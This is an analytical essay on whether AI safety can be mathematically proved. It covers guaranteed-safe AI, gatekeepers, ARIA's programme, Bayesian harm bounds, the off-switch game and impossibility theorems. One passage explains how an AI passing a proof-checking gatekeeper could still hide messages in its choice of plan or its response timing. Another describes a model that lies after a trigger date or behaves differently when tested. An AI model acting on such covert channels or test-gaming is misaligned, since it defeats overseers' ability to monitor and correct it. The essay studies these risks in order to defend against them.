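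Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague word with controversial cases, and that a proxy for it may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for the proxy. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need somebody to formalise what the system should do. That is a fair defence against rival approaches, but a proof of safety still needs the premise that the formal specification captures harm, and the reply doesn't establish it.

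### Proofs about an inexact world

The best-known objections concern the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" that a guarantee only ever covers a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. In one of his examples, engineers verified properties of the Perseverance lander's onboard software but proved nothing about the physical landing on Mars. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly argues in "Formal Verification is Overrated" that the three components only move the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world well enough. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

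Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She thinks they assume the only choice is between total certainty and a mere estimate, and she distinguishes three kinds of guarantee.

A yes-or-no proof shows that something always or never happens in the model, as the two-line proof does for the pump. A proved bound limits a probability. For example, engineers might prove that the chance of the rate exceeding 4 during a day is at most one in a million. A proof of convergence shows that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran for long enough. Suppose a computer simulates one patient after another and counts how many stop breathing. With enough simulated patients, the share who stop breathing gives the right probability for the model, but a rare reaction may not have appeared after the first million, and until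 enough patients have been simulated the hospital has only an estimate.

All three are relative to a world model, so the distinction doesn't answer Dickson by itself. Ammann's main answer is that a world model can be sound without being exact. A sound model allows everything that can happen, and may also allow things that can't, so a specification that holds throughout the model also holds in reality.

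Suppose the pump's motor is slightly unreliable. The engineers model it as delivering within 5% of the rate that the filter passes on, without predicting the exact flow. If they lower the filter's limit to 3.8, the motor delivers at most 3.8 × 1.05 = 3.99, so the rate stays below 4. The proof holds as long as the real error is never more than 5%.

A more cautious model makes every requirement harder to prove. Suppose a patient in pain needs a rate of 3.7. To be sure of delivering that much, the filter must pass on at least 3.7/0.95, or about 3.89. To be sure of staying at or below 4, it must pass on at most 4/1.05, or about 3.81. No setting does both, so the engineers can't prove A's and B's requirements together, even if the real motor is perfectly accurate, and they have to decide which one to give up.

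Small errors in the model can also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, it does so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a pump controller acts once a minute and ε is one in ten thousand. Over a day, or 1,440 steps, the guaranteed probability is about 87%. Over a year it is practically zero. The pump may still work all year, but the bound no longer gives any reason to expect it to.

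Dickson made the related objection that guarantees may be possible only over short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful if the system must pass verification again before it continues. She would also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup controller when they diverge. In the discussion below her post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is a good reply to an unconditional guarantee, but this one holds only if the world model is accurate, so engineers who have proved (a) still have reason to monitor for signs that (b) has failed.

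Human behaviour is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people cautiously, by allowing for a range of things they might do. If the model allows a chatbot's readers to do anything after an answer, some will cause harm in the model whatever the chatbot writes, so the verifier can never approve an answer. Ruling out some of those readers requires claims about human psychology that experts will dispute.

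Ammann largely accepts this. She recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't think it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. This concession matters because most of today's general-purpose AI systems work through natural language. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together do a lot of good, especially by protecting critical infrastructure. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't prove that a general-purpose system is safe.

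### Specifying less than safety

Critics also doubt that anyone can write down what people mean by safety. Ammann replies that engineers often don't need to, because they can specify which states a system must avoid in one setting without describing the rest of human preferences.

She gives the example of a design with two controllers. An advanced controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple backup takes over if necessary. The engineers prove only that the system always stays in a state from which the backup could bring it back to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe. They therefore need to look just a few steps ahead.

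For the pump, the backup might be a fixed rate of 2, and the theorem might be that the backup can always take over before the patient has received too much of the drug. This would please Clinician A, but Clinician B would point out that a patient who needs 3 is in pain whenever the backup is running. The engineers still had to decide which states the backup should bring the patient to, which A and B disagree about. The two-controller design makes the proof much easier but leaves the adequacy premise as disputed as before.

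A dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows how much the choice of specification matters. The machines build DNA to order, so someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds thought requiring a proof that each sequence is safe for humans amounted to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson thought such a proof would require simulating an entire human body.

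Ammann proposes a cruder test. To guarantee that a virus can't infect a human, she writes, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells for any pair that would let the virus in. If the test worked, it would need far less than a simulated body. But it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she agrees that parts of the plan are too hard at present. The test covers only human infection, so a virus that destroyed wheat could pass, and most people would want a longer specification before they called the machine safe.

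In a comment on Ammann's post, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes an even simpler approach. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and engineers prove that the machine can't make any others. The proof requires no biology because it shows only that the machine stays within the board's list. The biologists on the board do the difficult work of deciding what to permit, and if they disagree about a sequence, the proof holds whichever way the board decides.

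### AI systems that supply their own proofs

Omohundro developed this idea with the physicist Max Tegmark in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). They want powerful AI systems to prove that what the systems produce meets human specifications. They start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated requirement, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

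As with any proof checker, the recipient doesn't need to trust the author, which could even be a malicious AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into hardware, so that advanced chips, drones and DNA machines would not operate without a valid proof. They call the rules in such a device "provable contracts". Other contracts would govern how people may change the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

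They divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. AI could take over most of this, but they want to keep the specification "in the hands of humans", with AI helping to make sure nothing is missing. They compare the result to drug regulation. Society would agree on safety standards, and hardware makers would have to ensure powerful machines ran only programs with a proof of compliance.

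Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for provable contracts needs agreement on the safety standard more than most proposals do. When a drug regulator applies a standard that turns out to be wrong, doctors and courts can sometimes make exceptions. A provable contract is meant to make violations physically impossible, so people who reject the standard would have to live with it until they could win a vote to change it. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an enormous amount of work remains on the social design of these contracts. They also set aside complex requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier ones, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials.

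Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property cannot be proved, there is some way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

The inference depends on how completely the axioms describe the system. In the pump's model, the controller can propose any rate, so B's requirement can't be proved from that model, even if the hospital's actual controller always meets it. If the axioms describe a finite machine completely, any formal property that the machine always satisfies has a proof, at least by checking every state, though the proof may be too long for anyone to find. Even then, the argument can't show that the chosen property captures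 safety.

The steps that Tegmark and Omohundro considered hardest in 2023 have since become much easier. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models could turn a formal specification into code with a proof, a task they call "vericoding". Of the 12,504 specifications they collected, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 27% of those in Lean, 44% of those for the Rust verifier Verus, and 82% of those in Dafny, where an automatic tool fills in much of the proof. On the related task of verifying Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

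These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since AI agents wrote most of the 6.5-million-line proof about Signal's library in November 2026. Researchers still use the test, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes it as a main broad benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues also found that adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve results. A model passes if its code meets the formal specification, whether or not that specification is what anyone wanted, so progress on vericoding is progress on (a).

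Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small modern language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to analyse. If people use only verified tools in place of general AI, he expects them to lose to competitors who don't. He adds that someone can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action to take and carrying out the answer.

In his comment, Omohundro agrees that verifying today's large networks directly is unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world. The network may run any computation, but it must submit each solution with a proof, which the gatekeeper checks before the solution can have any effect. This answers the objection about parameters. The objection about competition is partly political, because a gatekeeper protects people only from systems whose owners have to use it. Omohundro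 worries that even small models running on phones may soon be able to do harm, so he wants to protect the infrastructure they might attack.

An AI might also pass the gatekeeper and still send hidden messages. Suppose it plans a pump's hourly rates for a day, choosing each rate from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.1. There are 41 choices an hour and 41²⁴ possible plans, so the choice of plan could carry about 128 bits, enough for a 16-letter message to an accomplice. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. If the specification asks for the lowest rate that covers the patient's predicted need in each hour, only one plan qualifies. The AI can then only give that plan or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. One commenter noted that it might still send information through its response time.

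Dickson asks how anyone would know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann answers that cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can tie a proof to a particular system. Developers can already do something like this for AI agents. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to prove to users that a particular safety filter ran before an agent replied. The method's developers warn against advertising this as a proof of safety, because the filter may be inadequate. There are also mathematical limits on what such filters can do in general, although *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that some particular policies can be enforced exactly.

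### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

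ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that many of the abilities he wanted would soon exist anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the rapid progress had also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Open availability makes a gatekeeper much less useful, because people can get the same AI without one.

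Ammann became the programme's director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models, and to apply them first to cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

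The change has made the programme less dependent on an agreed meaning of "safe". The original plan needed many governments and companies to accept specifications for what powerful AI may do. A team that verifies a firewall needs its users to accept a specification of what it should block, and security experts can usually find and fix mistakes in such a specification. ARIA made the change for other reasons, but the change has moved funding towards specifications that people are more likely to agree on.

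The meaning of "safe" is still disputed, though. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. One part of the programme therefore asks whose preferences a specification should reflect, and how to combine them when people want different things. ARIA has funded six teams to work on such questions, with backgrounds including economics, law and philosophy. Ammann wants them to make specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

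### A bound on the probability of harm

Engineers often don't know which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes considering many possible models, called theories, and blocking an action if a plausible theory predicts too much harm from it.

The system starts by giving each theory τ a prior probability, and updates it as data D arrive. The result is the posterior probability P(τ | D), which is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ). A theory gains weight if it made the data likely. Let h(τ) be the probability of harm that τ predicts for a proposed action. The cautious theory is the one that maximises

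P(τ | D) × h(τ).

Suppose the pump controller proposes a rate of 4 for a new patient, and there are three theories:

| Theory | P(τ \| D) | h(τ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is ordinary | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| The patient has undiagnosed sleep apnoea | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| The bag holds a much stronger drug | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The products add up to an average risk of 6.3%. If the hospital accepts risks of up to 10%, a system that used the average would approve the dose. The sleep apnoea theory has the largest product, so it is the cautious theory. Under that theory, the chance of harm is 50%, so a system that used it would refuse the dose.

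The proof that caution works is short. Let τ* be the true theory and let τ_c be the cautious one. By the choice of τ_c,

P(τ* | D) × h(τ*) ≤ P(τ_c | D) × h(τ_c).

Once the true theory has the highest posterior, P(τ_c | D) is no greater than P(τ* | D). Then h(τ*) ≤ h(τ_c), so the real risk is at most what the cautious theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with independent observations from the same source, the true theory reaches the highest posterior after some finite number of observations and keeps it. They don't say how many observations this takes. In the example, if the bag really holds a stronger drug, the true risk is 90% and the bound of 50% is wrong, because the true theory still has the lowest posterior. Bengio and colleagues also give results for observations that aren't independent, but these results hold only with some probability.

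The true theory must have a prior probability above zero. If nobody thought of bags with the wrong drug and that theory is missing from the list, its probability stays at zero no matter how much data is collected. Calculating these posteriors for a realistic set of theories would take an enormous amount of computing, so a real system would have to approximate them.

This proposal is appealing partly because it doesn't require a formal definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that someone has described harm, perhaps in ordinary language, and treat uncertainty about its meaning as part of the uncertainty about theories. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguity. If a nurse writes "don't oversedate the patient", the system can consider several interpretations until it learns which one she meant.

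It works less well for A and B. If one theory counts untreated pain as harm and another doesn't, but they agree about everything the monitors will show, no monitor reading could favour one over the other. The theorem doesn't apply to these two theories because it requires different theories to predict different data. The system would need data about harm itself, such as labels from clinicians, and Bengio and colleagues leave the collection of such data to future work. The system would learn the meaning of harm held by whichever clinician supplied the labels, so calling the result the true theory of harm would be taking that clinician's side. The hospital could tell the system to avoid whatever either clinician calls harm, but that is a decision about how to treat disagreement and doesn't follow from the theorem.

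Bengio has since worked on a predictor that would have no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that a system trained in a certain way could honestly predict the consequences of actions without choosing its answers to influence what happens. Such a predictor would be a more trustworthy source of h(τ). Its developers note that someone could still build it into a system that pursues goals.

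### Machines that are uncertain of human preferences

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes building machines that don't start with a fixed specification. He argues that they should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. He calls such machines provably beneficial.

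Dalrymple and colleagues describe the mathematical version as a game between a human and a machine. Both have the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so the machine has to observe the human to do well. A natural theorem to aim for is that the machine's behaviour benefits the human, given a model of how the human's actions reflect their preferences.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues used a small version of this game in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) to study whether a machine would let a person turn it off. Let U be the value to the human of an action that the machine is considering. The machine can act, which is worth U, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or let the human decide. A human who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive. On average, letting the human decide is at least as good as the better of the other two options:

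E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose a pump could raise its rate, which is worth +10 to the patient with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the pump raises the rate on its own, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it first requires approval from a nurse who knows which case this is, the nurse allows only the good increases, and the expected value rises to 7 because the nurse resolves the pump's uncertainty.

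The result depends on how often the nurse is right. If she is wrong half the time, asking her is worth only 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, and a pump programmed with that error rate would do better to ignore her. The machine therefore needs a good model of how people make mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data on human behavior usually fit many different sets of preferences, and that the conclusions can change a lot with the assumptions about how people choose.

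Russell's approach makes the written specification much less important, since the machine learns from a person's behaviour. But the game has only one human. A machine that learned from A would be beneficial to A, and B could accept the theorem that proves this and still refuse to connect the pump. Russell discusses this problem in his book and is sympathetic to giving everyone's preferences equal weight. That moral view is reasonable, but many philosophers reject it, so a safety proof that relied on it would have a seriously disputed premise. Even with one human, a machine can be beneficial to its user without being safe, because a machine that perfectly served a fraudster's preferences would not be safe for the people he defrauds.

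### Yudkowsky and Soares

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI don't demand a proof of safety. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from building one. They object that nobody understands these systems well enough to have decent grounds for confidence, which is a much weaker standard than proof. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful and useful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

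Tegmark and Omohundro would say this is too lax, because only a proof can protect people from an adversary much more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky has a reason to doubt that proofs would be enough. He argued in the same essay that people can't tell by inspection what an AI's plan would do if the plan is powerful enough to change the world's situation. A gatekeeper avoids part of this problem because it can check a proof about a plan that no human understands, but it checks only whether the plan satisfies φ. If people can't foresee what the plan will do, they can't be confident that φ forbids everything in it that would hurt them.

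This difficulty would remain even if everyone shared the same values. Hardly anyone disputes the plain-English requirement that an AI system should not kill everyone. But a proof needs a formula about things engineers can model, such as chips, networks and laboratories, and informed people could disagree about whether satisfying the formula would ensure the outcome they all want.

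## Proofs that AI safety cannot be proved

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out a proof that advanced AI is safe. If they are right, agreeing on what "safe" means would not help much, because nobody could prove that a system met the agreed specification. But their arguments also go from a theorem about a formal term to a claim about safety, so they should meet the same standard as proofs of safety.

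### Rice's theorem

Most of these arguments rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. It concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. "The program never outputs a number above 4" is semantic, because two programs that always give the same outputs either both have the property or both lack it. "The program has fewer than 100 lines" is not semantic. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

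The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Suppose such a program, H, did exist. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and runs H to check whether p stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H reports that p stops, and stopping if H reports that p doesn't. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H reports about it, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

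To get from this to safety, suppose somebody has a checker K that decides, for every controller program, whether it ever proposes a rate above 4. Take any program Q and any input i, and write this controller:

1. Run Q on i and ignore the result.
2. Propose a rate of 5.

If Q stops on i, the controller reaches the second step and proposes 5. If Q runs forever, the controller never proposes anything, so it never proposes a rate above 4. We could therefore use K to determine whether Q stops on i, for any Q and i. Turing showed that this is impossible, so K can't exist.

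The same trick works for every other non-trivial semantic property. A program that never returns an output either has the property or lacks it, so the second step only needs to run a program for which the opposite is true.

### General tests and particular programs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI. They suppose people have already written a judge, a function that takes a system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They conclude that no program can decide, for every AI system, whether the judge would return "true" for every output the system produces.

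The words "for every AI system" limit what the impossibility proofs rule out. No checker could tell, for every possible controller, whether it ever proposes a rate above 4. The engineers don't need to know this about their controller, because they added a filter whose behaviour is easy to prove. The two-line proof about the filter holds whatever program proposes the rate.

A yes-or-no question about one program is never undecidable in Rice's sense, because either a program that prints "safe" or one that prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which one does, and a proof can establish that.

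Rice's theorem does have a consequence for particular programs. For any axioms that a computer can list and that prove only true statements about programs, some controllers never exceed 4 but have no proof of this from those axioms. If every such controller had a proof, a computer could decide whether any given controller ever exceeds 4. It would alternate between running the controller on more inputs for longer and searching through more possible proofs, until it found either a rate above 4 or a proof that there isn't one. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide this question for every controller, so some controllers that never exceed 4 must lack a proof.

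*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. This conclusion matters most to someone who has to verify arbitrary programs written by others, because engineers who design their own system can often choose one they can prove things about.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Ayushi Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) makes a more detailed argument about neural networks. A system is a function from inputs to outputs, determined by its parameters θ. An alignment objective gives each system a score between 0 and 1, and the system is aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, for a chosen tolerance δ. A verifier takes a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of θ. The main result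 is that no tractable verifier can be both sound (certifying no unaligned system) and complete (certifying every aligned one).

Agarwal illustrates this with a family of simple systems. The system with parameter θ takes a number x from 0 to 1 and answers 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. Its score is 1 − θ, the share of inputs on which it answers 1. With δ = 0.05, a system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05.

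There are two arguments for the trilemma, one about computing time and one based on Rice's theorem. Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved that checking simple requirements on ordinary neural networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast in every such case would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of effort, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Rice's theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation, and for these no method works in every case. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because they have limited context and finite precision, so only the argument about computing time applies to them.

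The other argument is that a tractable verifier can't collect enough evidence to be both sound and complete, because it has time to test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that, whichever inputs it tests, an aligned system and a misaligned one could give the same answers on all of them. The verifier must then give both the same verdict. If it certifies both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete. For example, the systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A verifier that tested only those nine inputs would have to reject every aligned system in the family to stay sound.

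This second argument has a gap because it treats the verifier as a tester, while Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. In the example, the verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and very fast. Even a tester could do almost as well by trying x = 0.05. The system answers 1 there exactly when θ is below 0.05, so the tester misjudges only the system with θ equal to 0.05. Agarwal also proves a numerical bound on how many aligned systems a tester must reject, but draws the line between aligned and misaligned after the tester has chosen the inputs.

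A large network is harder to read than a single number, but the difficulty is again computing time. The two-line proof about the pump covers infinitely many rates without testing any of them.

The trilemma holds despite this objection if, as most experts believe, NP-complete problems have no fast solution, because the argument about computing time is then enough to establish it. But the objection does refute Agarwal's further claim that the evidence would be inadequate even if somebody found a fast solution.

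The trilemma is also a worst-case result, so a verifier that fails on some strange network can still work on the one a hospital wants to use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment is unsolvable, citing Agarwal's result, but accepts that such results leave some restricted systems and properties easy to verify.

### Systems that never make a false claim

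Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove something that sounds more alarming, which is that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their definitions are:

- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- A system is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
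- A system is an **AGI** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The simplest version of the proof considers a system S that always gives an answer, and gives the same answer whenever the question is the same. S's task is to say whether programs stop. Let G be a program that queries S about whether G stops, then runs forever if S answers yes and stops immediately if S answers anything else.

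Suppose S is safe. If it answered yes, G would run forever, and if it answered no, G would stop, so either answer would be false. S must therefore answer "don't know", and G stops. People who trust S can follow this reasoning, so they have a short proof that G stops. S can never answer yes, so it is not an AGI.

Retraining S to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new G that calls the retrained system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that answer at random and to planning problems. The difficulty also arises in finite problems. For any time limit T, some program has a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but a safe, trusted system can't give that answer unless it runs for almost T steps.

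The proof works, but people are vulnerable to the same trick. If someone asks Clinician A, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be false answers. A has to stay silent, and then Clinician B can correctly say that A won't answer "no". This tells us very little about whether A is a good doctor. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is better than AI in general, but their definition of an AGI makes failure on one such question decisive.

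Their definition of safety is even easier to dispute. For a tool that checks other programs, "safe" might reasonably mean that it never approves a faulty program. Someone who builds such tools would probably accept that definition, though they would more likely call the property soundness. Neither clinician would accept it for the pump. A controller that silently delivered 40 units an hour would count as safe because it made no false claims. One that kept every patient alive and comfortable would count as unsafe if it once displayed the wrong date.

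People who want AI safety to focus on catastrophes would also reject it, because accurate instructions for making a nerve agent contain no false claims. So would people who care about bias or privacy. These groups disagree about a great deal, but they all think a system can be harmful without saying anything false.

Panigrahy and Sharan call their definitions strict and note that real systems may rely on other meanings of safety. They also prove a version of their result for a weaker requirement, in which the system estimates the probability that a program stops and must be within 0.25 of the true value. But this requirement still defines safety by the accuracy of the system's claims, so it would not satisfy either clinician.

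### Tests, rare policies and "The Alignment Trap"

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no amount of testing can show that a language model is aligned. In his example, a model might have learned either to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Every test result from before that date would fit both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date.

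Arvan is right that a finite set of tests can't logically exclude later misbehaviour. On its own, though, this is general scepticism of the kind that the competent-judges standard sets aside, because every bridge has also passed only finitely many tests. Arvan's better reason for worrying about language models is that, unlike bridges, they can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

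Arvan's argument is about observing behaviour, but a proof can use the program's text. A filter that passed on min(r, 4) until 2026 and r afterwards would need an instruction that checked the date, and an engineer could look for one. Nobody yet knows how to rule out such a rule in a large neural network by inspecting its parameters, so Arvan's worry is much more serious there. In 2026, Apostol Vassilev made a related argument that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful use of an AI system.

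In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to prove in several independent ways that machine learning cannot produce safe AI. Yao calls a system perfectly safe if it causes no harm on any possible input. One theorem is that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete, which roughly means that one harmful input is enough to refute a claim of safety, but there may be no quick way to confirm the claim. The proof takes any logical formula and builds a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every input, and checking that is a famously hard problem. The argument is sound for the worst case but has the same limits as Agarwal's.

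Yao also argues that safe systems are extremely rare. With 4 yes-or-no inputs, there are 16 possible situations and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to assign a yes or no answer to each. If exactly one of these assignments is safe, a random one has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being safe. But this result depends on the assumption that only one is safe. If the only requirement is not to answer yes in one situation, half of the assignments are safe. Rarity may not matter much anyway. Working programs are also rare among random strings of characters, but programmers don't write them by choosing characters at random.

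Another of Yao's theorems is that the parameter settings that make a network safe by a margin of at least ε have zero volume in the space of all possible settings. Yao argues that a tiny change to a safe setting can always bring the margin below ε. This seems wrong when the margin is well above ε. Suppose the engineers want the filter's limit to be at least 0.1 below 4, and they set it to 3.5. They can move it a little in either direction and still meet the requirement, so the acceptable limits fill a whole interval.

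### Building systems that can be verified

Melo and colleagues think Rice's theorem still allows provably aligned AI. They want engineers to build systems from parts with proved properties instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to verify it later. In one of their designs, a judge checks each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect, and the system replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge is sure to accept. The combined system's outputs therefore always pass the check, whatever the AI proposes.

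For this to work, the AI has to finish its calculation, because the judge needs an answer to examine. An ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of operations, but an AI agent that runs such a network repeatedly may not. Melo and colleagues would therefore build in a guaranteed stop, such as a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. If a system always stops and accepts inputs of L bits, one can in principle verify it by checking all 2ᴸ inputs, though for a large system that is far too many to check in practice.

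They also assume that the judge accepts at least one output for every input. Clinician A's judge always accepts a rate of 0, so 0 can be the default. Clinician B's judge rejects 0 for a patient in pain, so the filter requires information about how much the patient needs. If the patient needs 5, B's judge accepts nothing, and the design fails. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

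Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guaranteed stop helps only with one system at a time. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. So even if every machine is finite, no general method can prove that a requirement holds in all of them. He also proves that, because an AI might rewrite itself, no algorithm can tell for every system whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

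The pump seems to be a counterexample. Its controller could rewrite itself every night, and the rate would still never exceed 4, provided that the controller couldn't alter the filter. Gumbau Mezquita would describe this as giving up some generality, because the filter limits what the whole system can become. That is reasonable, but A would gladly give up the ability to deliver an overdose. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one time, so a gatekeeper could refuse any rewrite that came without a new proof.

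### Accepting bounds

Another reply is to accept an imperfect verifier. Agarwal recommends this and describes what people can still have if they give up tractability, completeness or soundness.

Giving up tractability means waiting longer, which is practical for small networks. Giving up completeness means certifying only some of the systems or situations that are safe. Agarwal tried this with a small network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. A fast, sound method certified a smaller square covering 49% of the region, but could not certify one covering 64%. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it is only weak evidence. The network was 95% accurate, so it may have output less than 0.5 somewhere in the 64% square, in which case the verifier was correct not to certify it.

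Giving up soundness means accepting a small probability of certifying a bad system. If a system passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests is below about 3/n, so three million passes would support a bound of one in a million. That might be good enough for many purposes, but it assumes that the system will face similar situations in use and won't behave differently when tested, which Arvan doubts. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, and if A marks the tests, a patient left in pain will count as a success.

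### Adequacy premises for impossibility proofs

To show that a system is safe, a positive proof needs the premise that whatever satisfies φ is safe, while an impossibility proof needs the converse, that whatever is safe satisfies φ. Panigrahy and Sharan show that no trusted AGI, as they define it, avoids all false claims. It follows that no trusted AGI is safe only if every safe system avoids all false claims. Both clinicians would reject that premise, since they would still call a pump safe if it displayed the wrong date.

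A proof that nobody can *verify* safety needs an even closer match between the formal property and the ordinary meaning of "safe". No algorithm can decide for every program whether its output stays at or below 4. But a simple search of a program's text can decide whether it ends by passing its output through the pump's filter, and every program that does so stays at or below 4. A property that cannot be checked in general can therefore contain a narrower one that is easy to check. If "safe" is slightly narrower than the formal property, the difficulty of checking the formal property does not show that safety is hard to check.

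Rice's theorem largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any particular definition of safety. A's and B's requirements are both about what the pump's program does, and some programs meet each requirement while others don't. So there is no general test for either, and A and B can agree on this without settling their dispute.

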